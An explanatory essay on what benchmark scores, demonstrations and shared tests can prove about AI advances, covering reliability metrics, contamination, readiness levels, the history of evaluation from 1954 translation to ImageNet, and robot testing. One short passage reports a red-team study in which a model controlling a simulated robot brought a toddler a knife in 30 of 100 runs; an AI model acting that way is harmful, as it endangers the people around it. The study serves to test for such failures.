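# When a Benchmark Result Shows That an AI Approach Is a Real Advance

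## What separates a demonstration, a prototype and a proven system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, so its makers have to test it because they cannot tell from the design alone how well it will work. A new method usually reaches the public as either a demonstration or a benchmark score. A demonstration shows the system working on examples that its makers chose. A benchmark is a fixed task with data, a scoring rule and test conditions, on which different systems can compete. Some of these announcements mark real advances. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that predict the structure of proteins. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that those models had far outperformed every earlier method on a shared test called CASP. Other announced results do not hold up when somebody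 repeats the test under stricter conditions.

A prototype works, but nobody has yet shown under controlled, repeatable conditions that it has an advantage over existing systems. A proven system has shown its claimed advantage in fair comparisons, in trials run by outsiders and in its intended use.

### Three kinds of claim

"It can do this", "it does this reliably" and "it does this better than what we have" sound similar in an announcement, but they need different evidence. One example is enough to show that a system can do something. If a program has written a correct proof of a theorem, it can write one, even if it fails on others. To show that a system is reliable, researchers need to measure its success rate over many attempts, on tasks chosen without looking at the results. To show that it is better than an existing system, they need a controlled comparison in which both systems take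 the same test under the same conditions.

A model that can do a task may be far from doing it reliably. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, and ran every model eight times on each task. Muse Spark 1.1 produced a fully correct answer at least once in eight tries on 21.5% of the tasks, the best result of the nine. No model got all eight tries right on more than 2.6% of the tasks. The main ranking gives partial credit by averaging the share of an expert's checklist that each answer satisfies, and Claude Fable 5 led it with 56.4%. A press release could accurately present any of these three figures as the main result.

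Newer models can improve more in accuracy than in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each task five times. It measured consistency separately from accuracy, using the formula (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. The result is 1 when a system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The study's overall reliability score also covers rephrased instructions, faulty tools and the system's confidence in its own answers. That score rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The study used two benchmarks and one software setup for each, so the size of this gap may differ elsewhere.

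How reliable a system must be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. A reliable system may still be no improvement on the program it would replace, for example if it succeeds 95% of the time and the existing program succeeds 97% of the time at a tenth of the cost.

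### A small benchmark, part by part

Suppose a research group wants programs that can read the total from a photograph of a shop receipt. It collects 1,200 photographs and pays clerks to write down the correct totals. It publishes 1,000 of the receipts as training data, which developers use to build their systems, and sets the other 200 aside as test data. A system's score is the percentage of test receipts whose total it gives correctly to the cent. A public leaderboard ranks the systems, and the top score is the state of the art, meaning the best result so far on this benchmark.

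Freiesleben and Zezulka list the same four components for benchmarks in general: a problem, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a leaderboard. Systems that run on a general-purpose language model also need a harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and input format during a test. For the receipts, the harness might supply each photograph at a fixed resolution, add a calculator and allow one attempt. Adding a tool to enlarge part of the photograph could raise the score without any change to the model.

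Now a company announces a new system with a score of 88%. It credits a checking module, which adds up the items on the receipt and compares the sum with the printed total. Further runs fill in the picture:

| System | Correct receipts out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: report the largest number on the receipt | 140 | 70% |
| Older language model | 168 | 84% |
| New system without its checking module | 174 | 87% |
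| New system | 176 | 88% |

The simple rule and the older model are baselines, existing or simpler methods against which a new one is compared. The new system's lead over the older model is only eight receipts, few enough that luck could account for it, though its 88% looks impressive without a baseline. The run without the module is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributed. Here the module accounted for two of the eight receipts. The other six came from something else, perhaps a newer underlying model, so the company's explanation of its own success is mostly wrong.

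All of this assumes that the test receipts were new to the system. If the photographs and totals are on the web, they may be in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination), and the model can then score well by recall. The usual protection is a hidden test set, questions that the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can fit a system to them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Benchek and colleagues did so with their 160 accounting tasks and published ten others for practice.

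The number of attempts matters too. Pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, testers run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how likely it is that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. If a system reads a badly creased receipt correctly in 2 attempts out of 10, its estimated pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or 78%, compared with 20% for a single attempt. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this formula consistently underestimates pass@k, which makes comparisons unfair when testers have run different numbers of attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a problem only if all k attempts succeed. If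 each independent attempt has a 90% chance of success, a system is almost certain to succeed in at least one of eight attempts but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

What does a score establish by itself? In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error of a system f on a test set D is

R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct total, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For the new system this comes to 0.12. It is a sound estimate of the error on further receipts if the test data played no part in building the system, if the receipts are independent draws from one fixed population, and if there are enough of them. The estimate does not reach beyond that population. Whether the result holds on other data and in other settings, say on faded receipts from another country, is a matter of external validity. If the organisers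 advertise their benchmark as a test of "document understanding", they also owe an argument for its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability they name.

### The steps of evidence

Put in order of strength, the evidence for a new method has six steps.

1. The makers show chosen examples. If the examples are genuine, they support "it can do this". Nobody outside knows how many failures the makers left out.
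2. The makers publish a score of their own. Now there is a denominator, and with it a success rate. The makers still picked the benchmark, the harness and the number of attempts, and they were free to keep adjusting until they liked the result.
3. Somebody makes a fair comparison, running a strong baseline on the same tasks with comparable data, computing power and tuning. "Better than what we have" has no support before this point. Ablations belong here as well, since a fair comparison can show that a system wins while leaving open why.
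4. An outsider scores the system on hidden data. This guards against contamination and takes the scoring away from the party that profits from a high number. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a programme of this type in July 2026: developers volunteer their models, and the institute tests them on unseen data in a closed-off environment. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the data, metrics and scoring are common to all participants.
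5. Other people repeat the result in other settings. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, separates three degrees of this. The same code may give the same result again; an independent team may reach the same conclusion with its own version; or the ranking may survive reasonable changes of dataset, metric and random seed. A downloadable copy of the model can satisfy the weakest degree and leave the other two untested.
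6. The system succeeds in use. Real users bring inputs that no test designer thought of, and they count costs, delays and corrections that a score omits. They can also compare the results with those of their old way of working.

A demonstration shows a system working only on chosen examples. Even with an excellent score from its own makers, a system remains a prototype until it has done well in the comparison, the outside test and the trial in use. Systems do not always go through these stages in order. AI coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Such popularity is evidence that people find a product useful, but it cannot replace a comparison between two methods.

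### Technology readiness levels

Engineers had a scale for tracking a technology from idea to working product long before the current wave of AI. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits NASA researcher Stan Sadin with conceiving a seven-level scale in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. The table below follows the wording of the National Academies Press' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, which reprints NASA's criteria. The right-hand column summarises the machine learning adaptation in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), which adds a level 0.

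| Level | NASA | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | An idea with sound mathematics |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Application formulated | Proof of principle on simulated or benchmark data |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Sturdier, well-tested prototype code |
| 4 | Component works in the laboratory | Proof of concept on real, representative data |
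| 5 | Component works in a relevant environment | Handover from researchers to a product team |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Software of product quality |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational environment | Integration into existing systems |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | Finished system works under expected conditions |
| 9 | Success in an actual mission | Deployment with constant monitoring |

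Lavin and colleagues rate a system at the level of its lowest part, so an excellent model with an untested data supply counts as untested. They place the "valley of death" at level 5, where managers struggle to find the resources to turn a research result into a product. Teams often skip this level. The later levels address problems that a fixed test set cannot reveal, and *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 preprint by Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, describes them at length. At level 8, a team may run the new system in "shadow mode", on live inputs but without acting on its outputs. At level 9, the team watches for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that can degrade a model's performance without any visible fault.

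A level applies to one version of a technology, so a new model does not automatically get the level of the one it replaces. In NASA's example, the space shuttle's proven fuel cell design stays at level 9, while an engineer's idea for a major improvement to it starts at level 1. Lavin and colleagues are more lenient and send any changed component of a deployed system back to level 7 or earlier.

A benchmark score falls near the low end of this scale. It belongs to level 2 in the machine-learning version, while *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review of programs that rate surgeons' technique, puts models tested on limited or benchmark data at level 3. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of AI for a treatment that uses implanted electrodes, assigns level 4 to systems with results only on past patients'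 records and reserves level 9 for those adopted at several centres or cleared by a regulator. The levels are defined slightly differently in each adaptation, so "level 4" means little without its definition.

Readiness levels also don't measure whether a technology is better than its alternatives. From level 3 upwards, NASA's exit criteria require documented results that agree with predictions or, at the top, results from a real mission. None of them requires the new technology to outperform the old. A system can therefore reach level 9 and still be worse than its rivals. Brilliant methods can also stay at level 2 for years. The machine-learning version of the scale comes closer to requiring a comparison at level 8, where the recommended tests include A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one.

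### Three meanings of progress

The word "progress" is similarly ambiguous, and Qiu distinguishes three kinds. Benchmark progress is a better score on a fixed dataset under fixed rules. Method progress is a better technique under stated conditions. Problem progress is a better understanding of the real task, or a better solution to it, across a meaningful range of the circumstances in which people face it.

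A better score need not come from a better technique. The developers may have used more training data, more computing power or longer tuning, and the old technique might have improved as much with the same help. If the makers of the receipt reader trained it on ten times as many receipts as their rivals used, four extra points would be little evidence of a better design. Qiu therefore treats "state of the art" as relative to a dataset, a metric, a budget of resources and a date. He holds that a leaderboard normally establishes a score and at most a win over named rivals. It takes further experiments to learn why the method won and whether it would win elsewhere.

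A better technique does not always help with the real problem, because the benchmark may pose a different one. Qiu's main examples come from photography. Researchers who want to sharpen coarse images commonly make their test data by shrinking sharp photographs with a fixed formula, then score programs on how well they restore the originals. Real cameras lose detail differently, through the lens, the spacing of the sensor's pixels, noise and compression. Tests for brightening dark pictures can have the same flaw. Artificially darkening a well-lit photograph leaves its shadow detail in the file in altered form, whereas a camera at night may never have recorded that detail. A better technique for reversing artificial darkening can therefore do little for photographs taken at night.

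Qiu argues from two case studies in one field and does not measure how often a method makes one of the three kinds of progress without the others. The logic does not depend on images, though, and it also applies to methods with lower scores. A method that scores a fraction of a point lower on the benchmark, and so ranks lower on a leaderboard, may still be the larger advance on the real problem if it works with unfamiliar cameras or signals when its output is a guess.

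## Why did AI research begin to demand shared tests?

A few researchers in pattern recognition were comparing programs on common data by the late 1950s, but most of the AI field and its sponsors did not use shared tests until the late 1980s. They judged new methods by demonstrations, the appeal of the theory or the reputation of the researchers. These judgements led sponsors to pay for methods that worked only on prepared examples, and later to cut off whole lines of research that eventually succeeded.

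### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. According to IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), the machine "smoothly" translated more than sixty sentences.

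The dictionary held 250 words, stems and endings. Each had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, and six rules determined what the computer did when it met a given code. For example, Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. The linguists gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule used the ending after a stem to choose between the stem's meanings, such as "coal" and "angle" for *ugl-*.

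The rules worked because the linguists had picked sentences to suit them. Hutchins (2004) recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that none of the sentences contained a negative or was a question, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Most came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore", into which the program could have fitted other nouns. About twenty dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other topics. The linguists had written dictionary entries for these sentences specially for the demonstration, and these sentences impressed reporters most.

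Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence", and estimated that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. On the front page of The New York Times, Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. More storage would not have been enough, because a larger dictionary brings in more words with several meanings, and ordinary prose has structures that six rules looking at neighbouring words cannot handle. Dostert also cautioned that the event was a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, and that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. When his group began full-scale work in 1956, it studied the 1954 coding for a few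 months and then abandoned it.

Hutchins thinks the demonstration made sponsors more generous and less questioning than they should have been. By 1964 the US agencies paying for the research wanted it assessed, and they set up a committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. The committee also cited a test with physics documents, in which people who read uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

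ALPAC then printed samples from four recent systems next to sentences from 1954 and said the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this a major flaw in the method, since the recent systems were translating unprepared text and the 1954 system had been built for the sentences it translated. The objection is fair, but the committee did say that the early sentences were "simple or selected" and called them "deceptively encouraging". Its main findings were based on costs and reading tests, so they would stand without the comparison.

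The report ended most US government funding of machine translation for about twenty years. Its suggestion about evaluation got less attention. The committee had noticed that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and it put practical methods of evaluation at the top of its list of research worth supporting.

### Speech recognition, and programs with flattering names

Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people supply much of what they hear from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, so a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Furui (2015), an article with the same title, summarises Pierce's other charge, that the field had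 produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge because its researchers were having experiences instead of doing experiments. KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, quotes Pierce comparing the field's attraction for funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years.

Pierce's forecast was wrong. Programs used statistics to transcribe speech well long before any had a native speaker's understanding of the world. His complaint about experiments was sounder. Each laboratory chose its own vocabulary, speakers and microphone, so nobody could tell whether 95% accuracy at one laboratory was better than 85% at another.

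The computer scientist Drew McDermott found a related weakness in how AI researchers described their programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he objected to giving parts of a program names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all the researcher. McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understands anything, which the researcher could do only by pointing to the program's behaviour. But he still saw the field's willingness to explore weird ideas as the only way to make progress, according to the paper's abstract.

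Numbers alone did not settle such arguments either. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a speech understanding programme from 1971 to 1976 and set its targets at the start. A system had to understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the targets in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the sentences that five speakers read to it.

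People then disagreed about what Harpy had shown, because DARPA had not set a numerical level of difficulty for the grammar. Harpy accepted only sentences from a fixed network, in which an average of about 33 words could come next. Dennis Klatt of MIT, who reviewed the programme in 1977, put the figure at 196 for a rival system from the company BBN. That system understood only 44% of its test sentences, but its task was much harder. Harpy's defenders could reply that it used an artificial grammar, as DARPA had asked. Neither side could show which design was better, because the groups had worked on different tasks with different sentences. DARPA did not fund a successor programme.

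### How the 1987 tests worked

By the mid-1980s many US agencies were reluctant to fund any AI research, because the results had so often fallen short of what researchers promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a way to overcome this reluctance (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021, *Datasets*). Wayne brought in the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, to prepare shared speech data and organise the tests.

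*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first round. BBN used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to write 2,200 sentences of the kind a naval officer might use to question a database about ships. Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The organisers reserved roughly half the recordings for training and the rest for testing.

The original plan was to use 1,200 test recordings for each type of system, but the computers of the day were too slow, so the test used only 100 for each. The Bureau chose ten sentences from each of ten speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, and 25 sentences from each of four speakers for systems trained on one person's voice. The recordings went to Carnegie Mellon and BBN in the last week of February, for a meeting in March. Both groups had to process every sentence and report on all of them, including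 those their programs failed to parse.

Each group ran the test twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which and once without, and could change nothing else between the runs. Researchers express the difficulty of a grammar as its perplexity, roughly the number of words a system has to choose from at each point. Without a grammar, the perplexity was about 1,000. Comparing the two runs therefore showed how much of a good score came from recognising speech and how much from a restrictive grammar, which the Harpy result had left uncertain.

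At each laboratory, visitors also read 30 sentences each into the same model of microphone that Texas Instruments had used. Two of the three visitors were to wait for the system to recognise each sentence before reading the next. The systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour, and the groups processed the rest later. An audience at a short public demonstration could easily have missed that delay.

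Scoring needed rules of its own. "It's" counted as one word, "Hong Kong" as one and "Bering Strait" as two. A sentence was correct only if every word was right and the system had added none. For words, researchers came to use the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced by wrong ones, D the number left out, I the number wrongly added and N the number spoken. Suppose somebody says "show all ships in the Bering Strait now", and the system prints "show ships in the herring strait right now". It has dropped "all", replaced "Bering" with "herring" and added "right", so its error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Counting only the correctly recognised words would give a score of 75%, which ignores the added word. The 1987 rules required this simpler count and only encouraged groups to report all three kinds of error.

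The first round was much less secure than a modern hidden test set. Pallett's rules forbade the groups to tune their systems by running them repeatedly on the test sentences, but allowed several runs to compare different designs. Pallett admitted that such use amounts to training on the test and limits the test's future value. Each group could also use its own scoring software, and both had the full list of 2,200 sentences, to which some of the grammars had been fitted.

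Even so, it changed who chose the examples. DARPA's formal evaluations began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", according to the abstract of a talk by the linguist Mark Liberman at a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). A sponsor at a demonstration cannot tell a general system from one with entries written for that demonstration, as many of Georgetown's were. If somebody else picks the sentences and every failure counts, developers gain much less from choosing examples carefully. This also protects against honest self-deception, which was probably the more common problem. Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher whom Barocas and colleagues quote, called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

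Shared tests arose for reasons besides fraud. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace benchmarking to a longer history of collaboration, standardisation and competition. In machine learning outside speech recognition, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets and put them online in 1987. Researchers quickly adopted the collection because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones.

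### What followed, and why

By 1990 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system, which could handle voices it had not been trained on, had a word error rate of about 4% on the naval task with a grammar of perplexity 60, and 18% without a grammar. The organisers moved on to harder speech. A chart of DARPA results from 1988 to 2003, shown at the signal-processing conference ICASSP (2005), starts with prepared sentences read aloud and continues to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. In 2011 Microsoft researchers adopted deep neural networks and cut the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1% on a fixed set of telephone calls from a 2000 NIST evaluation. By 2017 the company had reached 5.1% on the same calls.

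Computers also became far faster in these years, and collections of recorded speech grew, so these figures do not prove that shared tests caused the improvement. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), argues that the tests were nevertheless the crucial factor. He calls the arrangement the common task framework, and others call it the common task method. Competitors all try to learn the same prediction rule from a public set of training data, and an impartial referee scores each submitted rule on a hidden test set.

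Donoho's explanation is mostly that shared tests make arguments easier to settle. When a referee can score a method automatically, nobody has to be persuaded by its theory, and an unknown student can beat a famous laboratory. Competitors can share their scripts, so a newcomer can start from a working program and try to improve it. Feedback also becomes quick. Church recalls that researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

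Small gains then add up. Liberman concluded from this experience, Donoho reports, that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. At 10% a year, the error rate halves in about six and a half years, although no single step looks like a breakthrough. Machine translation research revived in this way. A group at IBM trained statistical programs on Canadian parliamentary records in English and French, and DARPA then organised translation research around common tasks, with NIST as referee.

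Donoho goes further and says that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. This is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds, because a field can run such contests only if it has plenty of data and answers that are easy to mark, and those conditions make success more likely with or without a contest. Donoho also says that a winning rule is essentially ready for use, but concedes in a footnote that Netflix never deployed the algorithm that won its million-dollar competition to predict film ratings.

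Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, finds their success puzzling. In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that statistical theory requires researchers to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and used it millions of times. According to the theory, they should have ended up with methods that fit the test data and were useless elsewhere. Hardt accepts most of the usual objections to benchmarks, including that they discourage creative work, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Part of Hardt's explanation for their success is that the rankings of methods they produce are more reliable than the scores themselves.

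This practice led to a norm that Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, researchers justify a new algorithm largely by its performance on benchmarks. Developers may try any idea on the training data, however odd, and need no theory to defend it if it does well on the test, so even McDermott's weird ideas could earn respect.

### ImageNet 2012

Neural networks were one of those ideas. In 2012, most computer vision researchers still designed by hand the features their programs looked for in a picture, such as edges and textures. Many doubted that a network could learn such features from full-size photographs.

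ImageNet is a large database of photographs that some 49,000 online workers helped to label. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest with 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs. In 2012 they submitted five guesses for each of 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program made an error if none of its five guesses was right.

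The winner of the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, and won with 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The gap was nearly 11,000 photographs, far too many to be due to chance. The winning entry had also learned from ImageNet photographs outside the contest's own set, but the team's entry without those extra photographs had an error rate of 16.4%, still almost ten points better than the runner-up.

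Other people had set the task and kept the answers, so the sceptics did not have to trust the Toronto group's choice of pictures or its marking. Biologists later had a similar experience with protein structure prediction. The result did not show how much of the lead came from the network's design and how much from the quantity of data and the fast graphics processors that made training possible. Even so, it changed what other researchers built. By the 2013 contest, most entrants were using deep neural networks, and the winning error rate was below 12%.

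## What can a demonstration prove?

The organisers of the 2012 ImageNet contest marked every answer, so sceptics of neural networks could count AlexNet's mistakes. Viewers of a launch video cannot count the system's mistakes, because they see only the attempts that the makers kept. A genuine video proves that the system has done the task at least once. Whether it supports any stronger claim depends on how the makers chose which attempts to show.

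### The arithmetic of chosen examples

Suppose a robot manages to put a cup on a shelf in one attempt out of five. Its makers film ten takes and publish the best. Each take fails with probability 0.8, so if the takes are independent, the chance of at least one flawless video is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a robot fails four times in five, its makers still have an 89% chance of filming at least one perfect clip in ten independent attempts. Even if it succeeds only once in twenty attempts on average, they have a 40% chance.

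A much better robot, with nine successes in ten attempts, would yield a flawless clip almost every time. Such a clip is thus only about 1.1 times as likely with the good robot as with the bad one, so it barely helps a viewer tell them apart. A viewer learns more if the makers announce beforehand that they will film five takes and show them all. The good robot would succeed in all five 59% of the time, and the bad one 0.03% of the time. Five successes would therefore be more than 1,800 times as likely with the good robot.

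Five successes still leave a lot of room for failure. To find the lowest success rate that fits them reasonably well, statisticians ask at what rate p a run of five would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

At 95% confidence, the makers can claim only that the robot succeeds more than about 55% of the time. The same calculation works for any number of successes without a failure:

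| Successes in a row, nothing discarded | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 5% |
| 5 | above 55% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

These figures hold only if the makers fixed the number of attempts in advance and the attempts were independent, and only for the conditions in the film. For example, 299 successes with one plastic cup on one table don't show how the robot would handle a wine glass.

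Cuts in a film make selection more powerful. If a robot gets each step of a six-step chore right half the time, it completes the whole chore in 1.6% of attempts, so ten uncut takes would include a success only about 15% of the time. If the makers film each step ten times and join the best takes, they can assemble a flawless film 99% of the time.

Researchers can also select for failure. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to bring out failures and warns that the rates do not reflect ordinary use. The result proves that the model can fail this way and gives a failure rate for that one situation.

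### Why robots are hard to test

Robotics has a long record of missed forecasts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of them, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 remark that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

Outsiders struggle to check such promises partly because robots are much harder to test than language models. Anyone can give two language models the same question, but to give two robots the same task, a laboratory has to put every object back in its place and reproduce the lighting and camera angles. Another laboratory repeating the test needs the same robot, and even two robots of the same model leave the factory with slight differences. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) give these as reasons why most physical tests cover only a few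 tasks in a few scenes.

Physical tests are also slow. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) built two light boxes, enclosures meant to make conditions repeatable, and tested seven models in them. The tests took more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each, or over 20 hours of robot time. Even so, each model could be tried only once on each variant of a task, and one success in one try is only enough to support a success rate of at least 5%.

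A video of a robot can also hide its true speed, or a person steering it by remote control. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 included a household event with 38 teams. If anyone intervened in a run, Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its weight in the scoring. They also interrupted the robots in the middle of chores to make them fetch a parcel.

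Some demonstrations are more open than others. In September 2026 Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the company's new GPT-6 Astra model a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. A viral post of the results showed five attempts, so viewers could see that the good painting was not the first. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that Astra stopped for several seconds whenever it planned a movement, which made it too slow for most robot work. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that the model was "not very useful" at present but had "kind of shocked people".

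### Two races across the desert

DARPA judged driverless vehicles by racing them, so it didn't have to rely on their makers' films. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest over a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Most teams could probably have filmed their vehicle driving well on a good stretch of track, but DARPA chose the race route and revealed it to them only about two hours before the start.

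In the first race, on 13 March 2004, none of the 15 finalists completed the route, and the best covered little more than seven miles, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. DARPA held a second race, over 132 miles, on 8 October 2005. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them in under seven and a half hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes and took the prize, which had risen to $2 million.

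Each vehicle drove the course only once, so the race is weak evidence of how often the Stanford car would have finished. It is still much better evidence than a film, because spectators saw the 18 failures as well as the five successes, and each vehicle had many chances to crash over 132 miles of desert. The race can also be roughly compared with the one 19 months earlier, which no vehicle finished.

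### Shared robot tests in 2025 and 2026

A race suits vehicles that all have the same job, but recent robots run on general-purpose policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and their makers say they can do many jobs. Atreya and colleagues tested seven such policies at seven universities, using the same type of robot arm but not trying to make the test sites identical. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random, and the tester did not know which they were. The tester arranged a scene, chose a task and ran the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The scene had to stay the same only for those two runs. The tester then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one.

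The team collected 612 such comparisons. A standard way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each policy a strength θ so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because testers cannot tell which of two policies is stronger when both fail at an impossible task. To check the ranking, the testers also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total. The blind comparisons came closer to the ranking from all these runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours the new method, because the blind comparisons and the full set of runs used the same tasks and testers. A buyer also cannot learn from a ranking how often the best policy works.

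The BEHAVIOR Challenge, based at Stanford, measures success rates in simulation, where a computer can restore a virtual kitchen exactly but only approximate its physics. In 2025 the challenge had 50 household tasks, and a run counted as a full success only if it met every goal condition. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 entries. The winner completed 12.4% of its runs on held-out tests, and five entries never completed a task. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winners explain that the tasks they never completed usually had one step that needed great precision or a strict sequence. A film of such a task could look excellent if it stopped before that step.

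The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 tasks, and its rules forbade teams to run the same test cases repeatedly and submit the best result of each. The organisers ranked the leading teams on hidden tests, but teams also published their own scores on the public ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoLab and the company Anyverse Dynamics, gives a full-success rate of 45.4% over 1,000 runs. The robot succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks, so its makers could publish a film of it completing 88 different chores perfectly, even though it failed in more than half of its runs.

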